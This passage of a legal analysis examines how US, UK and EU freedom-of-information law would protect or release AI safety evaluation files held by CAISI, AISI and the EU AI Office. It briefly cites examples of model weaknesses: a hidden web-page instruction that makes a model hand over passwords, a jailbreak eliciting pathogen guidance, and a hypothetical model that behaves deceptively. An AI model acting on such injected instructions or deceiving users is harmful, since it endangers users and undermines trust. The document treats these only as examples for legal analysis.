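The order also could not have created a new exemption by itself, because Exemption 3 requires a statute. Under its closing provisions, the order gives no one a right enforceable in court. A developer that wants an enforceable promise has to get one in its own agreement with the government, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise those terms before opting in.

### What Exemption 3 requires of a statute

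FOIA's Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute protects from disclosure. That statute must leave the agency no discretion to release the information, set criteria for withholding it, or specify the types of matter to withhold. Statutes passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 specifically. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* explains that some courts read the withholding criteria narrowly and others broadly. The Department of Justice tells agencies that judges look for Congress's purpose in the words of the statute and won't accept an agency's interpretation in their place.

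Where the other statute forbids release, the agency also escapes the foreseeable-harm requirement.

### Cooperative research agreements

The cooperative-research law, *15 USC 3710a*, would help most with government-generated results. It lets a federal laboratory sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a company, under which each side contributes resources such as staff or equipment to a joint project. Subsection (c)(7) contains two secrecy rules. The first forbids disclosure of the company's trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For item A, this adds little to Exemption 4, except that the agency can no longer choose to release the information.

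The second rule covers information that the joint work produces. The laboratory's director may protect this information from dissemination and exempt it from FOIA for up to five years after it is developed. The rule applies only to information that would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information if a company in the agreement had supplied it.

That hypothetical removes the problem that made the Veterans Administration lose its hearing-aid case. Under the cooperative-research rule, a judge would ask what status the scores would have if the developer had produced them, and a developer's unpublished scores would probably be confidential commercial information. Five years is also longer than most AI models stay commercially important. Congress has since allowed more time for some technologies. The Department of Energy's *Interim General Guidance Regarding Up to Thirty-Year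 Protected CRADA Information* says that participants can request up to thirty years for information, such as nuclear technology, that might need that long to reach the market.

The protection isn't automatic. Guidance from OSTI, the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, describes reports that carry a legend stating the agreed withholding period, which suggests that withholding is meant to be a deliberate step. A requester could also argue that the word "may" leaves the director too much discretion to satisfy Exemption 3. The agency would answer that Exemption 3 also covers statutes that identify the type of information to withhold, and that this one does.

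Whether any of this helps CAISI depends on what kind of agreements it has with developers, and public evidence suggests they are not CRADAs. NIST described the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding (MOUs). In May 2026 a spokesperson said those partnerships were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's announcement of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI deals that month used only the word "agreements". CAISI does use the term "CRADA" elsewhere. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced one in March with a nonprofit that builds software for testing models without exposing the underlying data.

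The statute defines CRADAs by their content, so a testing agreement could qualify without using the name. Commerce could argue that an agreement meets the definition if a company provides an unreleased model and the government provides testers. It would then have to explain why it avoided the term with developers but used it with OpenMined, and show that the director had invoked the five-year rule. Signing the next round of testing agreements as CRADAs would be a much safer way to get the protection.

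### The 2015 cyber information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government and one another about cyber threats by protecting them from some lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), it also exempts the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" they share from federal and state disclosure laws. The statute defines an indicator broadly enough to include a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control.

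Some of item D could fit that definition. If a developer warns CAISI that a hidden instruction on a web page can make its model hand over a user's passwords, it is describing a security flaw in a computer system. A trick that gets the same model to explain how to culture a pathogen is a harder case, because using it may not threaten any computer system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says one could argue that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to update them.

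The act protects information that others share with the government, so it does not cover a weakness that CAISI discovers itself. It also does not cover AISI's reports, because its definition of the outside parties that can share under it excludes foreign governments.

The June order may lead to more frequent use of the 2015 act, because it directs agencies to form a clearinghouse where government and industry find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The order sets no confidentiality terms for the clearinghouse. Ropes & Gray suggests that the act may protect participants, but advises them to confirm that it covers what they exchange and warns that a litigant might later subpoena the vulnerability data.

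Companies also have to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is in force. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and on November 12 Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal on February 3 that ran until September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law then extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

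The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act. He told Roll Call that he would support a long-term extension only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year extension but the Senate version did not.

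As of December 6, 2026, KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) still described the funding deadline as unresolved. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) called another temporary funding law the most likely outcome and reported that lawmakers and the White House were discussing end dates in February or March. Such a law would presumably extend the 2015 act for the same few months, since Congress has renewed the act through funding laws each time so far.

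A lapse would not expose information that the government already holds under the act. Under 6 U.S.C. 1510(b), the act's provisions continue to apply to information obtained through authorised sharing before the end date. A developer's report of a flaw on December 10 would therefore keep the exemption, but if Congress has not acted by December 12, a developer reporting the same flaw that day would have to rely on Exemption 4.

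Congress can also close a gap in the law retroactively. The law firm alert *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that Congress changed the end date in the text, so the statute now reads as though it had never lapsed. A developer deciding whether to report a flaw during a gap can't know whether Congress will do this again. Daniel told Roll Call that he had seen little change in sharing so far, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

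### The NSA's statute and the Defense Production Act

The NSA has its own secrecy law, which does not expire. Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 provides that no law requires disclosure of the agency's functions or of "any information with respect to the activities thereof". Courts accept Section 6 as grounds for withholding records under Exemption 3, even when the information is unclassified.

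In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. NSA* (2012), a privacy group asked for the NSA's communications with Google after a cyberattack on the company. The NSA refused to say whether it had any. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal under this law, even for unsolicited messages that Google might have sent, because an answer could reveal what the agency was doing about weaknesses in commercial technology. An AI developer that takes part in the NSA's benchmarking process is in much the same position, so the NSA could probably decline to confirm that it had tested a particular model. The law's wording isn't confined to the NSA's own files, so CAISI could try to use it to withhold passages in its records that describe the NSA's tests, though it probably wouldn't cover a test that CAISI ran alone.

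In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act would have given the results strong protection. It forbids disclosure of information obtained under it if the company asks for confidentiality, unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defence, and it makes wilful violation a crime. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Voluntary testing agreements don't carry the same protection, because the government doesn't use section 705 to obtain the information.

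### Letters to and from a partner government

Exemption 5 protects "inter-agency or intra-agency" memorandums and letters that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. It is best known for protecting advice and drafts written before a decision, so that officials can argue candidly. CAISI could use it to withhold an internal memo on whether to trust AISI's methods. Withholding a subsequent letter to AISI would be harder, because a British government department is not a US agency.

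The Sixth Circuit took those words literally in *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017). The government had withheld requests for assistance it had sent to Austria and another foreign government, arguing that it shared a common interest with them. The court held that a common interest doesn't make a foreign government an agency. A trial court in Washington had reached a similar result in 2002 for documents that American and Chilean trade negotiators exchanged. Both decisions built on *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal because the tribes were pressing their own claims to water.

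Other rulings give CAISI some support. In *Hunton & Williams v. DOJ* (2010), the Fourth Circuit accepted that Exemption 5 could cover exchanges between the Justice Department and the maker of the BlackBerry phone once the two had agreed to pursue a common interest in a patent dispute. The D.C. Circuit held in 2008 that the exemption covered comments the Defense Department had requested from outside lawyers. CAISI could argue that it consulted AISI in the same way when it asked for comments on a draft test. The argument is weaker when AISI is representing British interests, for example when negotiating who may publish a result. Neither ruling involved a foreign government, and requesters who can choose where to sue have little reason to pick the Fourth Circuit.

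### The specimen file under the other exemptions

If CAISI tests a model outside the classified system and under a memorandum of understanding, these exemptions give item B little protection. Exemption 5 may protect drafts and officials' opinions, but generally not the scores in a finished report. The exemptions protect more if the NSA's process produced the scores, or if AISI did the testing and a US official classified its report as foreign government information. Classification matters for the British report because it looked vulnerable to disclosure under Exemption 4.

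More grounds for withholding might apply to item D, depending on who found the weakness. Officials might classify a serious weakness whoever found it. The 2015 act covers a flaw that the developer reported, if the flaw concerns computer security and the act was in force when the developer reported it. The NSA's statute would cover a weakness that the NSA discovered. If CAISI found the weakness in ordinary unclassified testing, the uncertain argument under Exemption 4 may be the only ground for withholding it.

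In item E, AISI's letters are best protected as foreign government information. Exemption 5 can cover CAISI's notes about them. CAISI's own letters to London, apart from any quoted material that another exemption covers, are open to disclosure unless an official classifies them or a court extends the consultant cases to them.

Classifying more of the file would solve many of these problems, but it would also make the results harder to use. Under Executive Order 13526, a person normally needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the contents to read classified information. Before CAISI can send a classified report to a researcher at AISI, it needs authority to disclose the report to a foreign government, and the recipient has to be able to protect it. The rules are looser for reports sent to the US, since the order lets American staff without clearances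 see some foreign government information if the country that sent it is satisfied with that arrangement.

Developers face the same difficulty, because the engineers who have to fix a flaw may not be allowed to read the report describing it. Ropes & Gray adds that giving a model to a US intelligence agency may itself raise security concerns in a foreign company's home country. Agencies can partly avoid these problems by preparing an unclassified summary for partners and engineers. Exemption 1 does not cover that summary, so if a journalist requests it, CAISI can withhold it only under the exemptions it would have used if it had classified nothing.

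## UK law: confidence, commercial harm and information from other states

The UK Act does not list AISI separately as a public authority, but covers it as part of a government department. That department was DSIT until July 2026, when the Prime Minister decided to divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The government's web page for the AI Security Institute now lists it under the Cabinet Office, so requests for AISI's records should go there.

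Three exemptions matter most for an evaluation file. Section 41 protects information that someone gave the authority in confidence, section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, and section 27 protects international relations and other states' confidences. Section 41 is absolute, while the other two require the public interest test.

### Information received in confidence

Section 41 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* has two conditions. The authority must have obtained the information from another person, which can be a company or another public authority, and releasing it to the public must be an "actionable" breach of confidence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains in *How do you apply section 41?* that a breach is "actionable" only if someone could sue the authority and would be likely to win, so an arguable case is not enough.

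To judge whether a disclosure would be a breach of confidence, officials use a test from the High Court case *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969). The information must have the "necessary quality of confidence", meaning that it is neither public nor trivial. The recipient must have received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret, and the person who supplied it must not have authorised the disclosure. For commercial information, the authority must also show detriment, meaning harm to the person it owes the duty to. A tribunal required this in 2010, when a funding body for English universities tried to withhold data about the condition of their buildings.

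A developer's unpublished account of how its model works should pass this test, but marking it "confidential" won't be enough on its own. In *Busby v The Information Commissioner and The Home Office* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal refused to protect a report on drug misuse that an advisory council had marked "confidential". The council's terms of reference called for openness, and nobody had explained why this report was different. A developer is safer with a written duty of confidence and a stated reason for it.

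Even a clear duty of confidence does not prevent disclosure if the authority would have a public-interest defence in court. Section 41 is an absolute exemption, but this defence means it still involves some weighing, with the opposite presumption to the ordinary public interest test. According to the ICO's *Information provided in confidence (section 41)* (2017), the confidence prevails unless the interest in disclosure outweighs it. An even balance therefore favours the developer under section 41 and the requester under section 43.

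Courts and regulators have accepted the defence where a document revealed serious failings. The Information Commissioner ordered a Welsh health board to release most of a report on a mental health unit because it indicated negligence that put patients at risk. The tribunal later let the board withhold the staff interviews behind the report, because the report already quoted them at length and publication was imminent. The same reasoning might support releasing a developer's finding that its model was dangerous while keeping the underlying transcripts secret.

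The ICO also gives a hypothetical example of a police force that publicly praises a new breathalyser while holding documents that show the supplier's doubts about its accuracy. Releasing the documents could be justifiable because it would correct a false impression. A similar argument would apply to a developer that advertised strong safeguards while privately giving AISI evidence that they were weak.

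### What counts as "obtained"

AISI's own findings normally fail the first condition of section 41, because an authority doesn't obtain what it produces itself. The Commissioner applied this rule to the culture department's dealings with Stonewall, a charity that ranks employers on how they treat LGBT staff. The department had obtained the rating Stonewall sent it, but not the submission it had created for Stonewall. By the same reasoning, a report that AISI receives from CAISI would meet the condition.

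Developers could draw a better argument from the ICO's medical examples. A hospital's X-ray of a patient can count as information obtained from the patient, and so can a doctor's notes on the patient's symptoms. Testing a model is a bit like X-raying it, so developers could argue that the results are information obtained from them. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view when it said that inspectors obtained their observations of raisins from the raisin company.

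The comparison is limited because the ICO treats the X-ray as a record of something the patient confided, while a test score may be new to the developer. The Commissioner also treated the conclusions of an NHS England report as the authority's own, although other NHS bodies had supplied the information behind it. Section 41 should cover the passages in AISI's report that repeat or would reveal the developer's secrets, but probably not the scores as a whole.

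The testing agreement itself is also hard to bring within section 41. In *Derry City Council v The Information Commissioner* (2006), someone asked what Ryanair paid to use the council's airport. The terms were in a fax that Ryanair wrote and marked "private and confidential". The tribunal treated the fax as a contract because the airline and the council had done business on those terms. Both sides had agreed the terms, so neither had obtained them from the other.

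Technical details in a schedule to a contract can still qualify as information obtained from the other party, as can that party's negotiating position before the deal. In some cases, a company's identity can also qualify. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held that when companies applied to a department for licences to export to Iran, the department had obtained their names from the companies themselves. A developer that wants to hide the existence of an unannounced model could rely on that ruling.

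Section 41 does not cover information that one government department simply receives from another. However, according to the ICO's *What if you are a government department?*, the exemption can still apply if the first department got the information from someone else, because both departments then owe that person a duty of confidence. Developers' documents that AISI brought with it from DSIT should therefore have kept their protection.

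### Trade secrets and commercial harm

Section 43 doesn't require the authority to have obtained the information from someone else, so it can cover all of AISI's own test results. The American exemption for business information may leave these out.

Its first part protects trade secrets. The ICO considers information a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. This definition can include customer lists and planned prices. It is wider than the American one, which requires a direct link to the production process. The authority doesn't have to prove harm, but the public interest test still applies.

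The second part covers information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm the commercial interests of any person, including the authority itself. "Would" means that harm is more probable than not. "Would be likely to" requires only a real and significant risk, but a lower chance of harm carries less weight in the public interest test.

Authorities often lose because they offer too little evidence of harm. In the Derry case, the council argued that disclosure would hurt Ryanair but never asked Ryanair, and the tribunal refused to speculate about the harm. *Keene v the Information Commissioner & the Central Office of Information* (2009) is closer to AI testing, because the government was trying to withhold its own evaluation of companies' bids. The tribunal discounted the claim that disclosure would harm the bidders, none of whom had given evidence.

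General statements that an industry is competitive don't help show commercial harm. In a 2018 case about the sale of an airport, the tribunal wanted a link between the specific information and the specific harm. For an AI developer, that might mean showing that a low score on a particular test would let a rival win a contract now under negotiation.

The authority normally has 20 working days to answer a request, so the developer has to produce this evidence quickly. The ICO's *What else do you need to consider?* describes consulting third parties as good practice but not compulsory, whereas the 1987 US order requires agencies to notify submitters. In practice, an authority relying on section 43 has little choice but to consult the company, because it needs the company's evidence, though it doesn't have to accept the company's view.

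If the developer proves likely harm, the authority weighs the public interest. Both sides could cite *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It describes AISI's work as dependent on voluntary cooperation, which supports protecting developers' confidences. It also finds that Britain lacks independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting, so AISI's results may be the only check the public has. The argument for disclosure seems stronger under section 43, because the ICO expects arguments for secrecy to concern the interest that the exemption protects, which here is the developer's sales rather than AISI's access to models.

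### Information from another state

Section 27 contains two exemptions. The first covers information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm Britain's relations with another state or its interests abroad. The second covers confidential information obtained from another state or an international organisation, whether or not its release would cause harm. According to the *Freedom of Information Act 2000 Explanatory Notes*, "State" includes any organ of a foreign government, so CAISI qualifies. The ICO counts the European Union as an international organisation, so the second exemption should also cover confidential reports from the AI Office.

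The second exemption has its own definition of confidentiality. Under section 27(3) of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, information from a state is confidential while the terms on which Britain obtained it require secrecy, or while the circumstances make it reasonable for that state to expect secrecy. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to sue over disclosure. CAISI can therefore meet it with a short written condition at the top of its report, and doesn't need a commercial interest of its own.

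Without such a condition, the Cabinet Office would have to show what CAISI could reasonably expect. The ICO's *Section 27* describes a 2008 case in which the Campaign Against Arms Trade sought memoranda of understanding between Britain and Saudi Arabia. The tribunal judged Saudi expectations by Saudi attitudes to secrecy rather than British ideas of openness. A requester could use the same reasoning to argue that CAISI has less reason to expect confidentiality, because it is subject to a freedom-of-information law and knows that an American court might order it to release its own copy. A written condition would largely defeat that argument.

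Under the same case, disclosure can harm relations if it makes them more difficult or calls for a diplomatic response to limit the damage, even if no one can predict how the other state will react. The harm must be to Britain, so annoying a developer is not enough by itself. The Cabinet Office could cite AISI's temporary loss of access to new models, reportedly at the White House's request, as evidence that British testing depends on American goodwill.

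Both exemptions require the public interest test, and governments have usually had strong arguments. In 2017 a tribunal accepted that there was a substantial public interest in reports Britain's defence attaché had sent from Sri Lanka during the last months of its civil war, but ruled that the need to keep confidential channels open clearly outweighed it. The ICO also doesn't count the interest of people in other countries, such as Americans, in learning about their own governments, because the Act exists to make British authorities accountable.

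An older note for British officials, *Confidential information obtained from a foreign government or international organisation*, set out a working assumption that they should withhold such information if the other state objected. The Cabinet Office can reasonably be expected to do so, but the tribunal makes its own decision. *Williams v FCDO*, in Solicitors Journal, reports a case in which the tribunal went through a briefing for David Cameron's 2013 visit to China passage by passage, upheld section 27 for some passages and ordered the release of others.

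The government can strengthen its case for withholding information by relying on several exemptions at once. Ashby's *Court Of Appeal Decision On The Interpretation Of The Freedom Of Information* discusses a 2023 case about section 27 and the exemption for government policy. The Court of Appeal allowed the public interests behind different exemptions to count together against disclosure, and the Supreme Court upheld that approach in 2025. For a CAISI report, the government could therefore count harm to a developer and harm to relations with Washington together.

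All three sections also allow an authority to neither confirm nor deny that it holds information, if answering would itself cause the relevant harm or breach the confidence. In January 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the government gives no running commentary on which models AISI tests, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That position is much harder to defend for a model whose developer has already announced that AISI tested it.

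### National security and the remaining exemptions

Section 23 covers information that came directly or indirectly from Britain's intelligence agencies, or that relates to them. It is absolute and requires no proof of harm. In *AL v ICO, The FCO and The National Archives* (2020), the Upper Tribunal dismissed an appeal against a refusal under this section. The exemption could matter to AISI, which has a joint research programme with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*. The centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The section lists only British bodies, so a report does not qualify merely because the American NSA wrote it.

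Where section 23 doesn't apply, section 24 exempts information if secrecy is necessary to safeguard national security, subject to the public interest test. A minister can certify that the exemption is needed. The government's description of AISI's work would support using this exemption. *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), sent to a parliamentary committee chair, said the institute's new name reflected a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The exemption would still be hard to justify for a routine coding score.

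Section 31 protects crime prevention and could cover a transcript showing how to make a model assist a fraudster. Section 22A protects unfinished research that someone intends to publish, if early release would harm the research programme or certain people and bodies connected with it. AISI could use it for test questions that would lose their value once developers trained models on them. Both exemptions are subject to the public interest test.

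AISI's fear of losing access to models fits better under section 36, which covers harm to the effective conduct of public affairs. For a government department, the exemption depends on a minister's reasonable opinion that disclosure would cause such harm. The tribunal in the China briefing case found the opinion unreasonable and rejected the claim to the exemption.

Section 44 is an absolute exemption that applies where another law forbids disclosure. Some regulators can use it because the statutes that let them demand information from companies also forbid them to disclose it. AISI has no comparable statute. The parliamentary committee listed AISI's lack of legal powers to obtain models as a gap. If Parliament grants those powers, it could add a secrecy clause, and section 44 would then exempt the information covered by that clause.

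### The specimen file if AISI did the testing

Suppose AISI tested the model and the Cabinet Office receives a request for the file. Section 41 mostly protects Item A, the developer's own material, and the technical description may also be a trade secret. The remaining risk is that something serious in the developer's results could support a public-interest defence.

Item B depends mainly on section 43, so the government's authorship matters much less than it would under US law. The developer can argue for secrecy, but it has to prove that disclosure is likely to cause harm, and the public interest test must also favour withholding. Scores for an unreleased model would probably stay secret until launch. Once customers are using the model, a finding that its safeguards fail becomes hard to withhold, because the ICO lists public health and safety among the reasons for disclosure.

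The names in item C may be personal data, which has its own exemption. In the rest of each transcript, AISI could withhold successful attacks under section 24 or 31 and might protect reusable test questions under section 22A, but it would struggle to justify withholding long stretches in which the model did nothing unusual.

Item D is better protected under UK law than under the American business exemption. AISI can argue that publishing an unfixed weakness would help criminals or endanger national security, and doesn't have to present the danger as lost sales. If the developer reported the weakness in confidence, section 41 may also apply. The public interest in a warning could still justify releasing a general statement that a problem exists.

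In item E, section 27(2) covers what CAISI wrote in confidence, but it covers AISI's replies only where they repeat CAISI's information. To withhold the rest of the replies, the Cabinet Office would have to show harm to relations or use another exemption. Item B is AISI's own report, and sending a copy to Washington doesn't make it information obtained from CAISI.

### The specimen file if CAISI did the testing

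Suppose CAISI tested the model and sent its file to AISI. Even if the developer never dealt with AISI, it may still have a claim under section 41. The ICO gives the example of a school that sends a council a report containing things parents had told the school in confidence. Both the parents and the school could sue the council if it disclosed the report. A developer that gave item A to CAISI in confidence is in the parents' position, and section 27(2) also applies if CAISI passed the material on in confidence.

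British law can protect item B more than American law can. An unclassified report by CAISI's own staff may fall outside Exemption 4. AISI's copy, however, came from another state, so section 27(2) covers it if CAISI asked for secrecy. Section 41 might also cover it and would avoid the ordinary public interest test, but the Cabinet Office would have to show that someone could win a claim for breach of confidence. CAISI has no sales to lose, so the claim would probably depend on harm to the developer and on whether anyone owed the developer a duty of confidence over findings the developer had not supplied.

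A classified report is easier to withhold in the United States than in the UK. If officials have classified it properly, Exemption 1 lets CAISI withhold it without weighing the public interest. In the UK, the American classification is strong evidence that CAISI expected confidentiality under section 27(2), and it may support a claim under section 24, but both sections require the public interest test. The test would also apply to an NSA report that the NSA's own statute would protect in the United States. Section 23 would avoid the test only if the report had a link to a British agency, for instance because GCHQ had passed it to AISI.

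A tribunal would probably not order the release of a classified American report on how to attack computer networks. A requester would have a better chance of obtaining less dangerous passages, such as the finding that a model on sale in Britain behaves deceptively. Even if CAISI regarded its decision to classify the whole document as final, a British judge could read it line by line and consider what harm releasing each part would do.

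Because items C and D came from the United States, section 27(2) is available in addition to the other exemptions. For item E, much as before, CAISI's covering letter can qualify as confidential information from another state, but AISI's questions about the results would have to be withheld on some other ground.

### Appeals, delay and the ministerial veto

If a requester complains, the Information Commissioner can order disclosure. On appeal, the First-tier Tribunal can reconsider the facts as well as the law and substitute its own decision. Further appeals go to the Upper Tribunal on points of law, and occasionally to the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court.

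Disputes over information requests can take years, and most AI models would be out of date by the time they were resolved. In *George Greenwood v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, a ruling published by the National Archives, Greenwood asked the business department on 5 December 2024 about its objections to the closure of two companies. On 10 February 2025 the department responded that it would neither confirm nor deny holding the information, and the tribunal decided the case in 2026. The 2018 airport ruling concerned a request from 2016, and another tribunal ruled in March 2012 on a request from 2009.

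A cabinet minister or the Attorney General can also veto an order to disclose. Under section 53, they do this by signing a certificate, normally within 20 working days, stating that they have reasonable grounds to believe the department complied with the Act. The Supreme Court weakened this power in *R (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015), when it quashed the Attorney General's veto of a tribunal order to release letters that the then Prince Charles had written to ministers. A veto to protect a CAISI report would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if the minister used it against the Commissioner's order than if the minister waited until a tribunal had heard the evidence and rejected the government's case.

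For item D, the developer may fix the weakness while the appeal is pending, but this doesn't necessarily help the requester. The tribunal looks at the circumstances around the time of the original request, when disclosure might still have been dangerous. A requester who loses for that reason can make the same request again once the weakness is fixed.

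## EU law: access to documents against the AI Act's duty of confidentiality

Two laws apply to an evaluation file at the European Commission's AI Office. Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to the Commission's documents, while Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep much of what it learns about AI models confidential. Article 78 doesn't mention the access regulation, and the EU courts don't appear to have ruled yet on how the two apply together. The best guide until they do is the case law on company mergers, medicines and an automated lie detector.

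### What the Commission can withhold

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) covers any document the Commission drew up or received, but according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission applies the regulation only to documents it has registered. Officials would almost certainly register a finished evaluation report, but they might not register thousands of raw test logs. A requester would then have to argue that the Commission can't limit a legal right by not registering documents.

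Under Article 4 of the regulation, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations, economic policy or personal privacy, regardless of any public interest in disclosure.

The Commission must also refuse access if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, legal advice or court proceedings, or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an "overriding public interest in ...". Subject to the same test, it must withhold papers on an undecided matter if their release would seriously undermine the decision. Once the Commission has decided, this last exception covers only opinions written for internal use. Because the public interest in disclosure must be overriding, an even balance favours secrecy, whereas under section 43 of the UK Act it favours the requester. The title of a scholarly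 article, *Anaemic existence of the overriding public interest in disclosure*, suggests that requesters rarely succeed on this ground.

These exceptions apply regardless of who produced the information, so the Commission can claim that disclosing its own test scores would cause commercial harm. An American agency may be unable to make that claim.

For most exceptions, the Commission has to examine each document and explain how its release could specifically and actually harm the protected interest. EU judges check this closely, except where the Commission relies on security or international relations. According to a ruling collected by Statewatch, a civil liberties group, one reason for this restraint is that legislators rejected proposals to define those interests more precisely when they drafted the regulation. A more precise definition would have given judges more to review.

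If the document came from a third party, such as a company or a foreign government, the Commission must consult that party unless it is already clear whether the document should be released, but it doesn't have to follow the party's wishes. It must also release any part of the document that no exception covers, and an exception lasts only as long as the content still justifies it. The Commission normally has 15 working days to respond, which it can extend by another 15 in exceptional cases.

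### The AI Act's duty of confidentiality

The AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, the national authorities that enforce the act and anyone else involved in applying it to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. This duty is meant to protect, among other things, trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of investigations and audits, and national security.

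The US and British exemptions are hard to apply to results that the government generated itself, because they require the authority to have obtained the information from someone else. Article 78 only requires that the authority obtained the information while carrying out its tasks. A score that the AI Office got by running its own test could meet that condition.

Article 78 does not clearly forbid release under Regulation 1049/2001, though. It requires authorities to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and the regulation is Union law. A requester could argue that officials must keep confidential information secret except where the regulation entitles the public to it. The Commission could reply that the duty would give developers little protection if anyone could override it with an access request.

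Authorities must also ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. Deletion could protect item A better than any exception, because the Commission can't release what it no longer has. Deletion is less likely to help with item B, because the AI Office would want to keep it as a record of its findings.

### Sending confidential information outside the EU

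Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. These can be bilateral or multilateral, but they must guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality.

The Commission does not appear to have announced such an arrangement on AI with either the United States or the United Kingdom. In July 2024, NIST described a dialogue between the AI Office and what was then the US AI Safety Institute as a way to exchange scientific approaches and techniques, which they can do without revealing any company's secrets. In March 2025, *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues) was still proposing ways for the AI Office and AISI to work together.

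Niestadt's *EU-UK digital cooperation* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service a year later, reports that the two bodies collaborate on AI safety and that the EU and UK have worked on shared ways of measuring advanced AI. It mentions no confidentiality arrangement for that work, though it does describe an administrative arrangement on online platforms between the Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator. That is some evidence that no equivalent existed for AI, but the Commission could have an unpublished one. The Commission has also signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore, according to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*. An administrative arrangement satisfies Article 78(5) only if it guarantees confidentiality.

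CAISI and AISI might not qualify even with an arrangement, because it isn't obvious that either is a regulatory authority. Both depend on developers' cooperation, and neither can issue fines. Britain might also struggle to guarantee confidentiality, because a tribunal there could order the release of an EU report that the government had promised to keep secret. But the EU text requires only "adequate" confidentiality, so a promise backed by a strong exemption may be enough.

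An AI Office official who wanted to send item B to London today would be wise to get the developer's written consent or remove everything confidential first. An urgent warning might be easier to send, because Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. It is unclear, however, whether that relaxes the conditions in Article 78(5). A short notice that a model has a dangerous flaw would be easier to defend than the full item D.

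Article 78(5) does not stop CAISI or AISI from sending its own report to Brussels.

### How deeply the Commission can test a model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and fining proceedings work under the AI Act. Under Article 2, the European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to query it. Testers may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, if this suits the evaluation's aims.

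An evaluation like that would produce a more sensitive file than ordinary testing. Item B might describe the model's internal workings as well as its performance, which would make it even harder to separate the developer's secrets from the government's findings.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. This protects the integrity of the test, but the developer may then never see the transcripts and could be unable to identify which parts contain its secrets.

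The Commission may appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf. Before appointing one, it has to consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with AI developers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must commit to keeping information confidential under Article 78 and to maintaining security protocols, and must delete data that is no longer needed. The EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy also applies to the expert. The Commission can end the appointment if the expert no longer protects confidential information adequately.

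### Who can see the Commission's file

If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a developer, Article 8 gives the developer access to the file so that it can defend itself. The developer receives the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the other documents in full. They may not pass the contents on, and they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation ending. The right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents and its correspondence with other authorities.

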